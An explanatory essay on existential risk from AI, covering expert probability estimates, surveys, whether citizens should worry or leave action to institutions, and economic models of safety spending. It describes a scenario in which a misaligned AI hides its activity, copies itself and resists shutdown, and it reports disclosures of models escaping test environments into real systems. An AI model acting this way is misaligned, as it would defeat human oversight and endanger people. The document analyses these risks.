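# Personal worry and public action on existential risk from AI

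## What is being asked, and how large the risk is said to be

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued about it for years. Most other people had little reason to follow the argument until September 2026, when a researcher leaving Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, raised the risk publicly and a senior colleague backed him.

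Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, after three years of research at Anthropic and its chief rival, OpenAI. He wrote on the social network X that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" and that this could happen within this decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

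Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, but this time two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Some critics suspected marketing, since the company was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon denied it, and told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left before any of his equity vested. That counts against a financial motive on his part, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast is right. Hubinger's 10% estimate was about systems that nobody has built yet. He considered the risk from current models low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026).

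### What the harm would be

Hubinger was talking about extinction risk, the chance that every human dies. Existential risk is broader. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an older page from an Oxford research centre, extends it to any permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, which it compares to a life sentence or severe brain damage in one person. A tyranny that people could never overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived. Many of the percentages in circulation refer to existential risk, but people often repeat them as if they referred to extinction.

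Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes to human extinction. In the first, people use a very capable AI as a weapon, for example to design a pathogen. In the second, people lose control of the AI itself. Developers train a system that can plan over long periods, and it ends up with a goal somewhat different from the one they intended. Being switched off would stop it from reaching that goal, so it hides what it is doing, copies itself to other machines and resists shutdown. It might then kill people because they are in the way, or take the resources they live on. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, once thought this kind of indifference more probable than malice, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). If AI systems were by then designing their own successors, people would have less time to notice and respond.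 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower process they call gradual disempowerment, in which one part of society after another drifts out of human control, with no sudden attack and perhaps no extinction. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control on this scale. Over the following summer, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

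### How large people think the risk is

People in AI call a personal estimate of this kind p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The best-known estimates span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Most of those below appear in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers from AI. The wording of two estimates comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and the time limit on another comes from *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025).

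| Who | Estimate | Of what | Within | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.9% or 99.99% | "doom", not specified | no limit given | *The AI Risk Spectrum*; Axios |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer | over 95% | "doom", not specified | no limit given | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | no limit given | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
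| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | 20% | "it turns out catastrophic" | no limit given | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | human extinction | three decades | Snoswell and colleagues |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | one decade | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | under 0.01% | "doom", not specified | no limit given | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

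These estimates are personal judgements about different questions. Amodei's 25% includes disasters that leave most people alive, so it is not gloomier than Hubinger's estimate. Hinton's figure is 50% in one list and 10–20% in others, and he told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

Surveys are a better guide to what the field as a whole thinks, because they don't select people for being quotable. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the largest such survey at the time in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In late 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in leading venues, and 2,778 replied. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from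 artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to that wording had a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Only 15% of the researchers responded to the survey, and those frightened of AI may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but a slightly awkward one, because the estimates of people who have hardly considered the question cannot carry much weight.

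Forecasters who work to stricter definitions tend to come out lower. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record at predicting nearer events) at 0.38%. The organisers counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. A more recent panel took up a lesser disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the median expert answers from May and June 2026:

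| If AI progress to 2030 is | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Sudden extinction would also count as a disaster of this kind, so a consistent forecaster can't give it a higher probability. Hubinger's estimate looks high next to these numbers. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave the lesser disaster a 5% chance of happening by 2050. Hubinger gives everyone dying more than twice that chance, in less than half the time. He may be right. Like others inside the AI companies, he sees models before the public does.

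Researchers at the other end see almost no risk. LeCun has called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist, wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. When the news site The Conversation asked five academics in October 2025 whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no. Several of these researchers think talk of extinction distracts from harms already under way.

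Anyone who asks a chatbot how large the risk is will probably get a figure close to 10%. Kauk asked 241 language models and found a median of 10%, with far less disagreement than among human researchers. Kauk thinks the models are most likely repeating what people have published, including expert surveys, so it would be a mistake to count their answers as a further opinion.

### Why nobody can check the estimates

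Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because asteroids have hit the Earth before. They count the craters, work out how often large impacts happen, and track the objects now in orbit. AI has no comparable record. Gold (2026) made this complaint about Hubinger's statement in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. People hear 10% from the head of alignment science and take it for an expert estimate, yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. The Future of Humanity Institute conceded long ago that no existential catastrophe of any kind has ever occurred and that nobody can rigorously quantify the total risk.

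To see whose estimates of long-run risk deserved more trust, the organisers of the 2022 tournament checked who had been more accurate on the 38 short-range questions that had come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, experts gave 8.6%, and it happened. This doesn't establish that the low estimates of extinction are too low as well, because a person can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about whether it will cause human extinction.

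The missing record is as much a problem for LeCun's 0.01% as for Yampolskiy's 99.9%. It is a reason to treat all of these numbers as uncertain, but not to replace them with zero. AI Impacts makes a modest case for collecting them anyway, on the grounds that they show many people in the field do not take safety for granted, and that a government deciding whether to regulate AI relies on some guess about the future even if it doesn't write the guess down. The numbers can also mean different things to different audiences. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, whereas a passenger who heard 10% from an aircraft maker would get off the plane.

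### Four questions in one

Someone who reads all this and asks "should I worry?" is really asking several things:

- How likely is the harm?
- Should I feel afraid of it?
- Should I do something about it?
- Should governments act?

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) reports no fear of extinction by AI but sees "tremendous value" in domestic and international political solutions to the dangers of advanced AI. Franzen thinks extinction unlikely, but a reader who accepted Hubinger's 10% estimate could answer the same way, on the grounds that a treaty might lower the risk and worrying would not.

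Worry is repeated anxious thought about a possible harm, while concern is the judgement that a matter deserves attention, which a person can hold calmly. Most opinion polls measure concern, so a poll in which most people call AI a threat does not show that most people worry about it.

Whether to act depends partly on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a safety law would cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.9%, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. With about eight billion people alive, the law would save eight million lives in expectation, even though by far the most likely result is that it makes no difference to whether anyone dies. For a single citizen, the same law removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying this way, which is a much smaller benefit but still worth having.

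The citizen also gets that benefit without doing anything. A lower risk of extinction is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped to achieve it. This creates what economists call the free-rider problem. Each person does best by leaving the work to others, but if everyone does this, the work does not get done. Companies can face much the same problem. A lab that slows down for safety bears the whole burden of the delay but shares the benefit with everyone, including its competitors. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon saw this among his colleagues, who recognised the hazard but kept working because a competitor would otherwise move faster.

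## The argument that citizens need not worry but society should act

Franzen has no fear of extinction but strongly supports political solutions, which can look inconsistent. If a danger deserves a treaty, surely it deserves some worry too. The division-of-responsibility argument tries to show how someone could hold both views, even about a danger they thought quite likely. It has four premises and a conclusion:

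1. A private citizen has almost no control over whether AI wipes out humanity.
2. Worrying about it does not protect that citizen, and it has a cost.
3. Safety from extinction is a public good, so people acting separately will produce too little of it.
4. Governments, companies and other bodies with money and authority can lower the risk.
5. So those bodies should act, and the citizen need not worry.

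### Who holds which part

Boaz Barak comes closest to stating this argument in full in *You will be OK*, a post meant to reassure young readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people expect AI to end in catastrophe. Barak is a professor of computer science at Harvard and works on OpenAI's alignment team. He thinks planners should prepare even for improbable catastrophes. But in his view, an individual facing "a certain probability X of doom that is beyond your control" does better to concentrate on the 1 − X chance that it doesn't happen.

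A little arithmetic makes the reasoning clearer. Suppose someone is deciding how to live. The expected value of any choice is

X × (value if doom comes) + (1 − X) × (value of that choice if it doesn't).

If a person's choice changes neither X nor how things go in the doomed case, it doesn't affect the first part of the sum. The best choice is then whichever is best if humanity survives, whether X is 1% or 60%. So Barak thinks individuals can mostly ignore doom unless it is nearly certain, while companies and societies should worry about it unless the probability is practically zero. The reasoning is weaker where a choice does matter in the doomed case. For example, someone who expected the end in ten years might sensibly save less for old age.

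The premise that reducing existential risk is a global public good comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), one of the founding papers of the field. Barak never mentions public goods. Bostrom wanted an institution through which all people would share the cost and responsibility fairly. He doesn't hold the rest of the argument, though. In the same paper, he calls for more public awareness so that people can have a constructive political debate about countermeasures.

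The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, says in its FAQ that existential dangers seem to be "the responsibility of nobody in particular". It gives this as one reason why people have neglected the subject, and tells readers that everybody can help in some way. Most people can probably help best by giving money, it says, because the division of labour lets specialists do the research while others pay for it. Its only complaint about fear is that blustering doomsayers cause too much of it and make sensible work look silly by association.

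Many people agree that institutions with money and authority should act on the risk, but they disagree about which institutions. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wants both voluntary steps by companies and government action that binds every company. Walther (2026), in *Tech Companies Can't Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone*, argues that the public can't rely on a handful of technology companies to prevent a catastrophe.

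### The free-rider problem at full size

Suppose a safety programme costs $8 billion, or $1 for each person alive, and each person would gladly pay $10 for the resulting reduction in extinction risk. If everyone pays $1, everyone comes out $9 ahead. But someone who pays when nobody else does funds only one eight-billionth of the programme, and gets about a billionth of a dollar's worth of safety for their dollar. And if everyone else is already paying, they can keep the dollar and lose almost no safety.

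The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, puts this as an inequality. If M is the effort that goes into reducing the risk, then

MSB(M) > MPB(M),

where MSB is the benefit to society of a little more effort and MPB is the benefit to whoever makes it. Leigh calls this gap the core reason why individuals underinvest in survival.

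Governments are in the same position. A country with 1% of the world's people pays the whole cost of its own AI safeguards, but its citizens get only about 1% of the benefit, so each government has reason to hope that another will pay. People not yet born also have a stake, if one counts their welfare, but they can't vote, bargain or sue. Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that existential risk combines the hard problems of getting countries to cooperate and getting people today to make sacrifices for future generations.

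Some writers, as in the short forum post *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, describe all this as a tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture each graze too many animals on it. One commenter doubts the comparison because the usual cure for a commons problem is to appoint an owner or curator who sets limits. "Public good" is the better term because one person's safety from extinction does not reduce anyone else's, whereas a pasture wears out as more animals use it.

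People have an incentive to leave the work to others, which is the free-rider problem and the reason the work needs taxes, laws or treaties. But that incentive doesn't make free riding permissible, just as the chance to save money doesn't make it permissible to dodge a fare.

### How much the conclusion excuses

The argument that citizens need not worry doesn't imply that they may ignore the whole matter. Its premises count against worry, which is a burden and gives no protection. Rough knowledge of the danger is much less of a burden, and a citizen who has never thought about AI can't tell whether a government is doing its part. Plenty of people do ignore the matter. Oliver (2026) describes in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?* travelling around London less than two weeks after Coxon's resignation and finding people reading their books as usual. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz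 grants in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that living this way has advantages, though it "leaves value on the table".

Barak's own conclusion is more moderate. He wants people to stay concerned without worrying. He compares this to driving, where a sensible person wears a seatbelt and then stops thinking about crashes. He also points out that a generation of Americans and Russians grew up with a real chance of nuclear war and still went about their lives. He tells readers to hold governments and companies, including OpenAI, responsible for preparing for the worst.

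Several readers were unconvinced. One replied that people rightly think about outcomes with a probability far below 50%, as when they avoid smoking or protect their children from tiny risks. This reader would call an outcome "not worth thinking about" only if its probability were well under 1%. Barak answered that the seatbelt example covers these cases, since a person has some control in them and can take a precaution. That seems right, but it shows how much the argument depends on the premise about control.

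Other readers were thinking more about jobs than extinction. They didn't know what to study, and thought that choices made now might matter a lot in a very unequal future. Barak expects AI to turn out well or badly for nearly everyone together, in which case private precautions would help little. If he is wrong about that, the argument doesn't cover unemployment, because a person has some control over a career. The argument is strongest for extinction, which nobody can escape by planning ahead.

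Some also suspected that people who work at AI companies lean towards optimism. In an addendum dated 1 January 2026, Barak separated two claims that the title had combined. He predicts that AI will most likely improve life for the vast majority of people. He also proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people should live from day to day as if they will be OK. The suspected bias is a reason to doubt the prediction. The working hypothesis rests mainly on people's lack of control over the outcome, so it doesn't depend on the prediction.

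A third version excuses most people but not those whose position gives them influence. The philosopher Huw Price comes close to this view in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Guarding against such failures is partly the job of institutions, and good ones have procedures for it, such as the checklist in an aircraft cockpit. Where the institutions don't exist yet, Price thinks their responsibility falls on other institutions and individuals who can influence the discussion. He had scientific journals particularly in mind.

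The mathematician Timothy Gowers is one such individual. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes agreeing to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman founded after winning a Fields Medal and giving up mathematical research. Tsimerman accepts that a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more than mathematicians can, but he wants everyone to help. Gowers says he resisted the subject for a long time because he feared it would bring moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He asks whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. He had once avoided reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, having heard that nobody could finish it and go on eating meat.

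His honesty exposes a weakness in this version. If only influential people have to think about the risk, everyone has a motive to decide that they aren't influential. It also isn't obvious that influential people's duty is to worry. Barak, whose job is partly to lower the risk, says that even people like him shouldn't spend all their time worrying, for the sake of their mental health and their work.

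### Asteroids, where the argument works

The asteroid 2024 YR4 is a recent example of a danger that citizens could safely leave to other people. A telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, and early measurements left a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The chance passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links the world's observatories and space agencies, issued its first formal warning, to the United Nations space office. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) notes that the protocol for such warnings was more than ten years old and nobody had needed to use it before.

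The estimate kept rising, from 1.6% to 2.3% and then 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The riskiest asteroid ever is no longer a threat*. CBS News' *Odds of asteroid YR4 2024 hitting Earth in 2032* reports that it then fell from about 3% on a Tuesday in February to 0.28% that Thursday. By 24 February, when IAWN sent out its *Final Notification* (2025), it was 0.004%, or one in 25,000. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, reports that James Webb Space Telescope measurements in February 2026 ruled out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

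The rise in the number over those weeks was normal, though it could have looked like a trend. At first, astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a certain stretch of space. If that stretch is 100 Earths long and includes the Earth, and the asteroid is equally likely to cross at any point, the chance of a hit is 1%. If better measurements cut the stretch to 33 Earths and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3%, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. Further measurements usually shrink the stretch until the Earth is outside it and, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* explains, the chance drops rapidly to zero. Detlef Koschny, who chairs the UN-affiliated group that would plan a space mission against an asteroid, told Scientific American while the odds were still rising that "for now I would not be worried".

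Koschny could say this because so many people were already at work. Three centres, one run by NASA, one by the European Space Agency (ESA) and one independent of both, calculated the orbit separately and compared results. NASA (2025) also credits its own planetary defence office, the UN space office, universities, private institutions and observatories around the world. According to Sky at Night Magazine, if a collision had looked likely, the warning network would have started working out the effects of the impact and how to limit the damage.

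A private citizen could not change the asteroid's orbit, and worrying about it would have achieved nothing. It would have been useful to support public spending on telescopes years earlier, and to follow official instructions if the odds of an impact had kept rising. The same is true today. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) reports 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids, of which 2,221 have some chance, usually tiny, of hitting the Earth, and very few people could name any of them.

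The asteroid 2024 YR4 would not have caused human extinction. It is about 61 metres across, big enough to wreck a city, but Bostrom thought an asteroid would probably need to be more than a kilometre wide to wipe out humanity. The case is useful because it shows how the institutions behaved.

### Where AI differs

Leigh treats the probability of extinction as depending on A, the stock of dangerous capability, which raises it, and D, the stock of defences, which lowers it. For asteroids, A is a fact of nature, so people can only work on D. For AI, companies add to A because it brings them profits or an advantage over rivals, and the free-rider problem gives them much less reason to add to D. Axios reported that in September 2026 lawmakers, investors and millions of other people were suddenly asking why anyone was racing to build a technology that its own makers thought might destroy humanity.

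It is also much less clear whose job it is to prevent harm from AI. Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that the cold made it too dangerous to launch. NASA officials objected to the warning, and managers at the engineers' own company overruled it. The institutions failed, but they existed, and everyone knew afterwards who should have prevented the disaster. Price wrote in October 2023 that AI had no such institutions yet. Several governments have since set up institutes that test AI models, but there is still no agreed procedure like the one for asteroids, in which a set threshold triggers a warning and each organisation has a defined role.

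With an asteroid, everyone also agrees on what success would be. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the study of existential risk has no such agreement, because the dominant approach builds in the values of a small and unrepresentative group. They point out that Bostrom's early definition would count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for another billion years without major technological progress. Most people would probably welcome that future. If the public leaves existential risk entirely to experts, those experts also decide what counts as a disaster and how much ordinary people should give up to avoid it. Cremer and Kemp want more democratic judgement in the field. Their objection has less force for extinction itself, which almost everyone wants to avoid, but it still applies to the question of what to sacrifice for safety.

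These differences do not make worry more useful, but they weaken the premise about bodies with money and authority. Such bodies can lower the risk from asteroids and are already doing so. For AI, it is easier to show that they could lower the risk than that they will. If citizens leave the problem to the people responsible, it may be that nobody takes it on, so there is more need for citizens who care whether anyone does.

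### If everyone stopped worrying

One person's worry makes no difference to whether AI destroys humanity, but it doesn't follow that the whole public's worry makes no difference. The same reasoning would imply that voters as a group don't affect elections, because a single vote almost never decides one.

The inference from one citizen to all citizens holds for worry as a private feeling, because eight billion people worrying in silence would leave the risk unchanged. It fails for anything that worry leads people to do, such as voting, donating or writing to politicians, because the effects of those actions add up. It also fails for concern. Bostrom thought democracies would find it hard to act decisively against an existential risk without some public support, particularly before the danger had shown itself. If he is right, a public that took "need not worry" to mean "may ignore" would remove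 one of the conditions for its governments to act, and the argument would undermine its own premise.

Defenders can reply that the argument is against worrying, not against voting, and that a person can calmly judge what matters and vote on it. This is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, and it fits what Barak says about holding governments and companies to account. But if the smallness of one person's effect is a reason not to worry, it also seems to be a reason not to vote. The defender has to say that a vote has a small chance of changing something that matters to billions of people, while worry alone has none. The reply also assumes that people who feel calm about a danger will still vote on it. If most people act only once they are frightened, a calm public might agree that something should be done and then do nothing.

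## How much a society should spend to lower the risk

Governments already decide how much to spend on road barriers and drinking water, where a little more money would save a few more lives, and economists have a standard method for such decisions. That method gives surprisingly large spending figures for lowering the risk of extinction from AI, even if the risk is far smaller than Hubinger's 10%.

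### The price of a small risk

The method relies on the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Suppose people will pay $1,000 each, on average, to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. A group of 10,000 people would then pay $10 million in total to prevent one death on average. This puts the value of a statistical life at $10 million, without anyone having to say what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

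Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers either ask people what they would pay to lower their risk of death or look at what people do, such as how much more workers earn for servicing nuclear reactors and how much households spend on smoke alarms. American agencies rely mainly on wage data. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

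At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth this much to one person:

1% × $10 million = $100,000.

At $100,000 per person, the total for 340 million Americans is $34 trillion, more than the US economy produces in a year. The figure is questionable because most people don't have $100,000 to spare, and the studies behind the method usually deal with risks about a hundred times smaller. But it is the price of protecting all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more, and a country could spread the payments over a decade or two.

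Suppose a $34 trillion programme would remove the whole 1% risk, and every dollar buys an equal share of the reduction. One person who contributes $100,000 pays for one part in 340 million, which lowers their own risk of death by about three in 100 billion. At $10 million a life, that is worth 0.03 cents to them. It is worth the same to each of the country's 340 million people, or about $100,000 in total. The country therefore breaks even, but the contributor loses almost all of their $100,000. Even if the programme cost a hundredth as much, the benefit to the contributor would be worth only 3 cents.

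A smoke alarm is a better buy for a household than a contribution to reducing AI risk because the household that pays for the alarm gets most of the protection. This difference is why the division-of-responsibility argument can support large public spending but almost no private spending on one's own safety. A donor who cares about the other 340 million people would also count the protection they receive.

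### From a price to a budget

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses this price to estimate how much to spend each year. He starts by noting that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so spending a similar share of GDP to reduce it might be worthwhile.

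Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. People who stayed at home in 2020 had a private reason to make part of the sacrifice, since they were also protecting themselves, but nobody has that kind of reason to pay for AI safety.

His model has one typical person standing in for the whole society. This person divides their income between consumption, which they enjoy now, and safety spending, which lowers the chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a period of about ten years. They should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar buys only as much extra chance of a future as the consumption it replaces is worth. Jones rearranges that condition into

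s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here, s is the share of income that goes to safety, δ is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. The average American consumed about $56,000 in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth roughly 180 years of consumption. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, and Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum for it. With a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, which would justify spending almost 2% of GDP.

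In the full model, each extra dollar does less than the one before, and some of the risk remains however much society spends. The main version has these inputs:

- With no safety spending, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone.
- Money can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

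The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which brings the risk down from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also changes the inputs one at a time:

| Change to the main version | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
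| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in 33.1%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the proportion of runs where it was zero fell to 12.8%.

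Society should spend nothing on lowering the risk if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones's rough test for this is to multiply three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years the spending lasts, and the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. Spending nothing is best if the product is below 1. In the main version, the numbers are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which gives 3. The product drops to 0.6 if spending is five times less effective, and to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

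With the model's other inputs unchanged, spending stops being worthwhile once the risk over the decade is below about 0.3%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is about 0.05% a decade if spread evenly, so according to this model, a society that believed it would spend nothing.

That result depends heavily on Jones's assumption about how much spending reduces the risk. In the main version, the first 1% of a year's GDP, about $290 billion, removes only 0.7% of the removable risk. If a young field has some cheap and useful projects, its first few billion dollars should remove much more risk per dollar, and some spending would make sense even at the superforecasters' odds.

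A second economic model gives even larger numbers. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and can permanently give up a share of everyone's annual consumption in return for a safe future with very advanced AI. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and at least 10% to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later. Growiec and Prettner present the lower odds as in line with LeCun's low estimate, but the figure usually attributed to LeCun is under 0.01%, about 200 times smaller.

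These are prices for removing the risk completely. Growiec and Prettner don't model whether money could do that, so their percentages, unlike Jones's, can't serve as budgets. Their results also depend heavily on risk aversion, roughly how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At the level they consider realistic, the planner would refuse to build the AI if the chance of immediate extinction were above 0.28%. At the lowest level they try, the planner would in many cases accept almost any chance of extinction for faster growth. Growiec and Prettner say readers should treat the results with due caution.

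### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley avoid much of this by estimating the cost of specific projects. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they take their risk estimates from Ord, who gives 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war over the next century. The combined risk is about 17% for the century, or 1.85% per decade. At that rate, an average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

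Their list includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the projects lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
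2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and loses 7% of its value each year, it is worth $646 billion today.

That is well over $400 billion. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the projects pass the test even if future generations don't matter. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose cautious inputs. They think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, the official $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

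Other countries would benefit too, so a $1 trillion programme with the same effect could pass the test for a group of countries that shared the cost, even though it would fail for the United States alone.

However, the largest items in the $400 billion are for biosecurity, and Shulman and Thornley allow only up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. By their cautious calculation, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. Even if the risk from AI is only 0.05% this decade, the superforecasters' rate, the money would be worth spending if it removed 3% of that risk. This threshold is much lower than the one in Jones's model because the sum is much smaller.

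### Counting people who may never live

Bostrom reaches far larger figures by including everyone who could live in the future. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, the number of future lives is

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶.

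Bostrom then considers cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. This saves 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, or 100 million, as his paper correctly states. The Future of Humanity Institute repeats the calculation in its FAQ but gives the answer as ten times the value of a billion lives, or 10¹⁰, which is a hundred times too high. That figure would be correct for a cut of one millionth, so the error probably came from leaving out the percentage point.

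A second calculation, which appears in both places, is wrong in the other direction. It allows for future minds that run on computers, which could bring the total to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Bostrom gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives, and considers a cut in risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The product is 10³⁰ lives, but Bostrom gives a hundred billion times a billion, or 10²⁰, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. His conclusion, that even the tiniest cut in existential risk may be worth more than saving a billion lives, is the same despite an error of that size, so the argument is not much help in setting a budget.

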